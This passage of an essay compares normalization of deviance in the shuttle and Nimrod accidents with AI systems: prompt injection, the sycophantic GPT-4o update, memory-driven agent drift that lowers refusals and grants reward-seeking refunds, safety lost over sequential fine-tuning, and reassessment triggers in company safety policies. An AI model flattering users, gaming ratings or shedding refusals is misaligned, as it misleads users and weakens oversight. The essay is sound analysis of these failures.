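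One remedy is to treat a change in the standard as a change to the system and require someone outside the project to approve it. The US nuclear rule does part of this by requiring approval when an operator departs from the calculation methods in the safety report. NASA, by contrast, let the same manager impose the launch constraint and waive it.

### Drift without an official decision

Organisations can also become less safe without anyone formally accepting a fault. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as having three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to move work towards the third boundary.

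Rasmussen's theory mainly concerns a system that moves towards a boundary, while the boundary itself can stay fixed. People don't notice this movement because a well-protected system has several defences. If one person takes a shortcut, another defence usually holds, so nobody finds out how little margin remains. Rasmussen therefore recommended making the boundary visible to the people who work near it. A fixed trigger can help do that, provided somebody knows where the boundary is.

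Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, used the term *practical drift* in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to describe how units adapt written rules to their own work. He studied an incident in April 1994 in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Helicopter crews had become used to entering the area before fighters had searched it, and did not switch to the radio frequency and identification code that the fighters used there. Such adaptations caused no trouble while the units operated separately, but when they met, each expected the others to be following the written procedures.

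The departures that Vaughan studied went through formal reviews and left a long paper trail. The units that Snook studied needed no such approval to drift from their written rules. The rules themselves stayed the same, so comparing successive versions would not have revealed the drift.

### Nimrod: a reassessment that assumed the answer

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry for the British government, examined how the aircraft had become unsafe.

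The danger had built up over decades, as modifications to an already poor design made a fire more likely. A press report, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, dates the badly placed hot-air duct to 1969. About ten years later, engineers added a cooling unit that drew hot air through the duct in flight. About ten years after that, the aircraft received permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which could let fuel overflow and run back towards the duct.

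The Nimrod did get a reassessment. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* (2009). It missed the main dangers because the people involved widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the work became an exercise in documentation instead of analysis.

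If the RAF had been counting accumulated change, this safety case would have reset the count and made a dangerous aircraft the new reference version. The Nimrod accident is only partly comparable to Challenger, because NASA knew about the O-ring damage and kept accepting it, whereas the Nimrod's design flaws had lain dormant for years.

### Hindsight, learning and production pressure

Knowing that Challenger exploded makes it easy to see warnings throughout its history. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that the engineers' analysis and the successful flights had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

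Hindsight is also a problem for Vaughan's own theory. Challenger, Columbia and the Nimrod became famous because they ended in disaster. Many organisations must have accepted similar anomalies without harm, but nobody has counted them, so these cases cannot show how often normalization leads to an accident.

However, managers could have seen some of the danger without hindsight. The night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, they compared temperatures only for the flights that had suffered O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later included the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. (These figures match the field joints; the nozzle joints were also damaged in warm weather.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all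 be among the seven damaged ones was less than 1%. That may overstate the evidence available that night, because NASA might not yet have known about the damage on the latest flight. Without that flight, the chance is still only about 1%.

Normalization can be hard to distinguish from legitimate learning. Designers often begin with cautious limits, and experience can give engineers good reason to relax them. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so grounding it after each anomaly would have ended the programme.

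One useful test is whether engineers relaxed the limit because they understood the fault or only because nothing had gone wrong. If they understand the fault, they can predict the next result, and a failed prediction should make them reconsider. The 0.171 inches of erosion was a failed prediction. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. The foam decisions also do poorly on this test because, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off.

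A run of safe outcomes is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of disaster is p each time, independently, the chance of n safe results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that the record does not rule out with 95% confidence. For the 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster, p could have been as high as 12% per flight. For the three harmless ramp losses in the Columbia briefing, it could have been as high as 63% per loss. The briefing's figure of 112 flights was much less informative than it looked, because most of those flights had no known loss from the ramp.

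Other accounts of Challenger put more weight on schedule pressure or missing information. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who made the launch decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, but Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and that the question was how they defined the risk. The evidence is mixed. Several senior officials told the Commission that they had been unaware of important parts of the problem, but Thiokol and NASA's booster managers had briefed headquarters in detail on the erosion in August 1985.

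Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises Vaughan as concluding that no rules were broken. This is too strong, because NASA required launch constraints to go to a higher level of management, and the O-ring constraint apparently did not. Normalization was also incomplete. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in writing that the company risked losing a flight, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!"

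Production pressure is one of the conditions in Vaughan's theory. Her best evidence that it is not the whole explanation is that NASA stopped flights to fix other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, under the same pressure. The schedule helps explain why NASA did not spend time on the O-rings, but not why it considered them less urgent than the duct. A looser schedule would give engineers time to investigate, but they would also need a reason to reopen a question they thought they had settled.

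### Applying the idea to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He uses it to describe gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in *agents*, systems in which a model can take actions such as running commands. A central concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.

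Rehberger's evidence, as summarised in daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, includes acknowledgements by Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google of weaknesses such as prompt injection and data theft. Rehberger argues that competition leads organisations to deploy agents anyway and to bypass controls such as human oversight, and that they mistake a lack of successful attacks for security. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) shares the concern in a post recommending the essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before an attack causes serious economic harm.

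This evidence shows that companies release products with known weaknesses, but not that their standards have moved. To establish normalization in Vaughan's sense, a researcher would need to find a limit a company once held and a series of decisions that relaxed it after harmless breaches. A company that never set a limit may be taking too much risk, but it has not drifted from its own standard. Revisions to AI companies' written safety thresholds are a more promising place to look. For agents, a researcher could track whether users approve actions by hand less often after long periods without incident.

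Rehberger's point about the absence of attacks is stronger than the shuttle analogy suggests because an attacker, unlike an O-ring, can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing. A year without attacks on a widely used agent may therefore be even weaker evidence of safety than 24 successful launches were for the shuttle.

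## How small changes combine in AI systems

An AI product such as a chatbot or an agent consists of a trained model and the software and rules a developer builds around it. The developer can change any part between full assessments, often without altering the model. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. A *reward signal* is a rating used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

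| What changes | Example | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further on legal documents | The model |
| Reward signals | Training starts to use thumbs-up ratings from users | The model, once the developer trains with them |
| System prompt | A new instruction asks for shorter answers | The system around the model |
| Tools | The model gains a web browser | The system, unless the developer also trains the model to use the tool |
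| Memory | An agent stores lessons from earlier tasks | The system |
| Computing power per answer | The default reasoning effort drops from high to medium | The system |
| Safety filters | A filter blocks fewer requests | The system |
| Permissions | An agent may send emails without asking | The system |
| User population | More people ask a chatbot for personal advice | Neither |

Because many changes to an AI system don't alter the model's weights, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers keep version records of prompts, tools and memory policies as well as models, and test changes to any of these before release.

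Even changes to the weights can be hard to track. Developers often train *adapters*, small sets of extra weights for one task, and later merge several of them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging can invalidate the assumptions behind each adapter's tests. An adapter that looked harmless in testing may also gain wider powers when loaded into a working agent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

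The best-documented case of AI changes combining badly is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users instead of helping them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For these updates, engineers often tested many small adjustments to training separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

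OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believed the changes had jointly weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. If the primary signal had 60 of 100 points of weight, adding one 20-point signal would cut its share from 60% to 50%, and adding three would cut it to 37.5%.

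The combined model then went through several checks:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.
- In an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users received the new version, they seemed to like it.
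- Some of the staff who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

So OpenAI did test the changes together, which is the usual way to catch interactions. This failed because none of the tests that counted towards the decision measured the quantity that had changed.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes OpenAI's internal decision. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI chose it because of its performance figures. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

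OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised them absurdly. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March update that staff called GG, and it was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore restored the previous version, which no one had shown to be free of sycophancy.

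OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even without perfect measurements. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It said one lesson was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that by late July OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

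The April update combined several changes in one release, so it is evidence of interaction and not of a long accumulation. Altman's remark about earlier updates may indicate drift over more than one release, but OpenAI published no measurements of it. Even the evidence of interaction is incomplete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams identified the same cause. If that change was enough to cause the sycophancy by itself, the episode was mainly a case of one badly tested change. Georgetown Law also cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish sycophancy scores for the model with each change alone and with all of them together.

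People were also using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, according to OpenAI. The same amount of flattery could therefore do more harm in 2025 than in 2024.

### Changes around an unchanged model

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all outside the model's weights.

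On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Combined with other prompt changes, this made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

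Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The three were never all in effect at once, because Anthropic had undone the first two before it made the third. The cause was hard to trace. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported, and the brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only when they removed lines of the prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests. Anthropic now runs broad tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. The episode concerned quality, not safety, but prompt changes could weaken a safety behaviour in ways that are just as hard to detect.

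Agents that store their own lessons can also change without a developer releasing an update. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved strategies from them. Its weights stayed the same, but with those strategies in its context it refused only 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

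In another of their experiments, an automated search ran for 20 rounds to find a better way to organise an agent's coding work. It produced an innocuous-looking design in which the agent wrote three solutions independently and picked one. But the agent tended to pick the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a check at round 50 would not have revealed a problem. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten queries are a coarse test, but the result suggests that accumulated change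 does not always appear as a slow trend.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Researchers have known for some years that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), for example, reports this effect in two models trained on mathematics problems, film reviews or code. More recent experiments fine-tune a model several times in a row.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Meta's small model Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in succession. After each subject, they calculated a safety score out of 100 from tests of refusal, truthfulness and bias. They then repeated the sequence with their own protective method.

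| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Points lost | Protected fine-tuning | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 91.4 | | 91.4 | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 89.8 | 1.6 |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 87.1 | 2.7 |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 1.9 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 83.4 | 1.8 |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 81.6 | 1.8 |

Without protection, the first step alone would set off most triggers. The protected sequence is a closer example of sub-threshold change. The model lost at most 2.7 points at any step, so a reviewer who allowed a loss of 3 points per update would have approved all five, even though the total loss was 9.8 points.

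The protective method uses both kinds of comparison. During training, it penalises departures from the previous version's answers to safety-related prompts. After each subject, it measures what share of 200 harmful requests the model refuses, and retrains the model if that rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's. The safety score still drifted down despite this fixed reference. One likely reason is that the check measures only refusals, while the score also includes truthfulness and bias.

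Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained each model on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. They measured how many of 240 harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | Compliance before | Average after three tasks | Range across orders |
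|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

Every sequence ended with more harmful compliance than the original model. Even three successive batches of code examples alone raised compliance by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

The effect of training on a task depended on what came before it. Training Llama on science questions added 4.6 points when it came first, but 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came after code and summaries, depending on the order of those two. A developer who tested the science update only on the original model would have greatly underestimated its effect on the model in service. Order made little difference in Guo and colleagues' own three-subject experiment, where ordinary fine-tuning always ended between 40.5 and 44.9, so the importance of order probably varies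 with the tasks and the measure.

The effect of later updates also depends on how the developer first taught the model to refuse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared several kinds of safety training and then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. Models that had learned a fixed refusal phrase lost their refusals fastest, while models that had learned to explain in natural language why a request was harmful kept them best. Two models with the same safety score at their full assessment could therefore lose safety at very different rates under the same later updates.

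These experiments used small open models, mostly of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ran at most five rounds of updates. Automated judges scored the models' responses to harmful requests. Companies that release large commercial models add safety training to their updates, but the unprotected sequences in these experiments did not include it. The experiments show that safety can erode through a series of harmless-looking updates, but not how fast it erodes in the products most people use.

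### Results without steady accumulation

Damage from successive updates does not always accumulate. In four of the twelve Mistral and Llama sequences that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran, compliance was lower after the third task than after the first. In one Mistral sequence, compliance rose from 52.1% to 65.4% and then 72.9%, before falling to 57.9%. These changes total 35.8 points regardless of direction, but a reviewer who compared only the first and last versions would have seen a rise of 5.8 points and missed the peak.

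Developers can also prevent most of the erosion. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 stored safety prompts into each round and trained the model to keep matching the original model's outputs on them. Averaged over three orders, Mistral ended up complying with 46.7% of harmful requests and Llama with 4.9%, both slightly below where they had started. This method builds a fixed reference version into the training, but it also preserves the original model's faults, such as Mistral's high compliance rate.

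Training on ready-made safe answers to the same prompts cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 1.0%. But the model also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 13.0%, while its scores on the three tasks barely differed. If a reassessment trigger measured only harmful compliance, this change would have looked like an improvement with no downside.

The type of training may make a difference too. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studied reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. The method also limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Models trained this way on tasks such as mathematics and coding kept their safety behaviour on five tests. However, Shao and colleagues found a gradual decline over 200 training steps in models that set themselves coding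 problems and solved them. The starting models may explain the difference, because Shao and colleagues used versions that had not had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The subject cannot explain it, since both studies involved coding.

Studies of successive public releases also give a mixed picture:

- *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance stayed fairly stable within model families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% on one test, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%.
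- *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reported that attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. With three runs per model, these figures indicate a direction more than exact sizes.
- *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology prompts to three versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable, but version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, with no improvement in detecting harmful ones.
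- *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. That is not necessarily a loss of safety, since a model can answer a sensitive question harmlessly.

None of these is a clear case of small losses adding up. A new generation usually comes from a new training run with its own safety training, so earlier losses may not carry over. But the studies do give a reason to test intermediate versions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write working code that is also secure. For three Chinese model families, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened in the middle generation and then narrowed, so comparing only the first and newest versions would have suggested steady progress.

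*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that an updated model's better overall score can hide errors on cases that the old version got right.

### How capability gains multiply

The changes discussed so far weakened safety behaviour, but others make a model more capable, and their combined effect can grow faster than their individual sizes suggest. Developers can improve a trained model with *post-training enhancements*, such as better prompts, new tools or a method for choosing among several answers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared these enhancements on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

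Their measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing power C, and an enhancement then raises its test score. Let C′ be the computing power that would have produced the higher score without the enhancement. The gain is

C′ / C

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance, on the tests where they helped, by more than training with five times the computing power would have. Any extra training the enhancements needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

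Because each gain is a ratio, independent gains multiply. Three enhancements with a gain of 1.6 each give

1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 4.1

The three increases of 60% multiply to 4.1 times the original level, while a reviewer who added them would expect 2.8 times. Each increase alone is well short of a fourfold rise in *effective compute* (training compute combined with gains from better methods), which company policy has used as a trigger, but together they exceed it.

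Multiplying the gains is exact only if each enhancement works as well on the improved model as on the original. If two enhancements correct the same mistakes, the second adds less. If the second gain shrank to 1.3 and the third to 1.1, the total would be only 2.3. An enhancement can also work better on a stronger model, as prompting a model to reason step by step typically did, and then the total would exceed 4.1.

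Davidson and colleagues describe a case that could fit either pattern. Training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text produced a gain of about 5 on science tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests. Adding *majority voting*, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, raised the combined gain to more than 6 in science and more than 2,000 in mathematics. Most of these figures are lower bounds, so dividing one by another does not give the contribution of voting. Davidson and colleagues were unsure how much improvement such enhancements could provide together.

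*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a better training method as varying with computing power. A method that gives a 1.6-fold gain on a small model might give a larger or smaller gain on a large one, so a developer who multiplies gains measured at different scales may get the wrong total.

The 2023 figures come from older models, and developers have since built many of those techniques into ordinary training, so they cannot simply count the same gains again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a newer, informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements contribute a further threefold gain in efficiency per year. Spread evenly over twelve monthly updates, that is about 10% per update. If the gains multiplied, the total would pass fourfold after about 15 months, even if there were no new model and no single update looked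 large.

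## What AI companies' safety policies count

AI developers have mostly written their own reassessment triggers, in voluntary policies on catastrophic risk such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first version of each called for new tests when effective compute had grown by a stated multiple. By the end of 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had replaced their multiples with verbal descriptions, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. Anthropic has published the most about why it changed its trigger, so the rest of this section is mostly about its policy's history.

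### Fourfold compute or three months

The policy Anthropic adopted in September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months in any case. The three-month rule was meant to cover fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements, whose gains can multiply without a new training run.

Anthropic also wanted the tests to leave a buffer by showing that a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. If so, when the next tests came due after a fourfold increase, the model would still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) away. Small increases could not add up to a fourfold increase without triggering new tests, because the increase was measured from the last round of tests, however many steps the developer took in between.

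This depended on predicting a margin, which Anthropic's methods could not do with confidence. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this in an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, kept on its page of policy updates. It had also not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. This makes a model look weaker than it is, so the real buffer is smaller than the measured one. Anthropic thought this did not matter at the time because its models were far enough from the thresholds.

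The review also disclosed that the latest tests had finished three days after the three-month limit. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

This resembles the sequence Vaughan described at NASA, in which an organisation breaches its own limit, no harm follows, and it relaxes the limit. But Anthropic itself disclosed the breach, and its main reason for the change concerned the quality of the tests, which is a better reason than the absence of an accident. There was also only one overrun, of three days, rather than a series of such decisions. The change still had a real drawback, because twice as much could now happen between full assessments.

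### Six months since the last full assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the 2024 rule that a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this standard if its effective compute had increased fourfold, judged by automated tests in the relevant domains, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements by the calendar because it had no better way to measure them.

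The reference version stayed fixed until a comprehensive assessment reset the count. Suppose each new release multiplies effective compute by 1.5. None comes close to the fourfold threshold on its own, but four together multiply compute by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, so the fourth needs a comprehensive assessment.

The time limit covered changes that the fourfold test could not measure. Twenty prompt changes and a new tool might not register as a gain on any of the automated tests, but the system would still be due for reassessment after six months. A team can also argue about whether a gain is really fourfold, but not about whether six months have passed. However, the time limit does not account for how much changes during those months.

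How much effective compute grows in six months depends on the pace of progress. The current policy gives an illustrative year in which training compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, it grows threefold in six months, and the six-month limit applies first because a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, and the fourfold test would apply first, after less than four months. The six-month limit therefore matters most when progress is slow and the fourfold test when it is fast, so a developer that drops either is relying on an assumption about the pace.

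Some critics thought the six-month interval was too loosely worded. The policy committed Anthropic to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had risen fourfold, and to do a comprehensive assessment if either had happened. One outside critic said it would be better to promise an assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy was puzzled, and replied that it already promised this. But others in the exchange observed that the rule seemed to fix only when an assessment had to start, not when it had to finish, and that without a definition of "routinely" it might not even fix the start. The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended six months at most, but he was bothered that outsiders could not point to a clear commitment. In practice the difference might be a few weeks, which is small compared with six months but would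 matter more if AI development were faster.

Anthropic applied the rule in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4. In an addendum to the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic reasoned that the new model was not notably more capable than Opus 4, so the policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. It ran some of the tests anyway to keep track of capabilities. Opus 4 had been comprehensively assessed, so Anthropic was comparing the new model with the reference version, and more than three months remained before the rule's time limit. Skipping the full assessment was reasonable under the rule, and the voluntary tests provided some results for the next comparison to use.

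### More capable than anything already analysed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. It has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a new public model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. Anthropic publishes system cards much more often than Risk Reports and says that it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness, so a less thorough analysis can reset the baseline for measuring accumulated change.

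In the same series of releases, each model is 1.5 times as far along as the last. If each has a system card that analyses the relevant risks, every new model is only 1.5 times as far along as the best model already analysed. If Anthropic does not consider that difference significant, none of the releases triggers the test, and the test does not require anyone to add up the increases.

A good system card does reassess the new model, because it reports fresh tests. If those tests measure the model against a fixed danger level, they will reveal a gradual approach to that level. The approach can be missed when a card relies on the model's similarity to its predecessor, whose own card relied on similarity to the model before it.

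Risk Reports are due at regular intervals, so they can catch changes that don't trigger an earlier assessment. Here too, the wait can be a little longer than the interval suggests, because since July 2026 a report has needed to cover models only as of a *coverage date* up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes one report on 1 January with a coverage date of 2 December, and the next on 1 July, a model released on 3 December may have to wait almost seven months to be covered. A version that Anthropic releases and replaces between two coverage dates need not appear in any report. Anthropic's reason for the change was that very recent developments made it harder to produce a thorough report, which is much the same trade-off as in 2024.

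For internal models, the test is whether a model's risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those Anthropic has already analysed. If Anthropic determines that they are, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. There is no deadline for making that determination, so Anthropic controls when the 30 days start.

The policy also counts changes to safeguards, which many triggers leave out. Each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous one. This compares each report only with its predecessor, but each report must also assess the remaining risk in absolute terms, which should reveal a long decline in the safeguards.

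A periodic review helps only if the reviewers check the right things. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen requests and answers. The gap had lasted eleven months, longer than the maximum interval between two reports, before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

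The depth of analysis also varies within a report. The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 70 pages on misalignment, of which about one page covers "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". That may well be enough if the other models are weaker versions of those two, but the grouping is still an important decision because it determines which models are analysed at length.

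Anthropic had made a firmer commitment shortly before the rewrite, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. "Clearly" is as vague as "significantly", but later models are always compared with Opus 4.5, so a series of small gains must eventually require a report. Anthropic published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it wrote the report rather than depend on that judgement alone. It is sensible to do the extra work early if a developer can no longer tell reliably whether a model has crossed a threshold.

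### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version drops the compute multiple and applies to a new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI's examples include new frontier models, significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability.

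The main test is good at catching accumulation, because a capability threshold does not move when a new version comes out. If ten small updates bring a model to the threshold, the tenth has a plausible chance of reaching it. The example about incremental updates is less suited to catching accumulation, because it focuses on the size of the latest gain, and a series of unsurprising gains may go unnoticed. Much depends on whether somebody runs the lightweight automated tests on every update. The framework provides for such tests, with deeper investigation when a result passes a set level.

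The framework also tracks only a few severe risks, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update less than two weeks after it published the 2025 version of the framework. Even if OpenAI had applied the trigger strictly, the update would not have met it, because the framework did not track sycophancy.

How a company classifies a model can affect whether it publishes a system card. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at coding, but OpenAI had already assessed a more capable reasoning model. That is a fair argument about the most extreme capabilities, but a weaker one about reliability or refusals, where a less capable model can easily be worse.

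In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 trigger is instead a "meaningful" or "material" change, and Google DeepMind leaves open what the change is measured against. This kind of trigger can allow lighter assessment, as when Google DeepMind extended its Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case to later models.

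| | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
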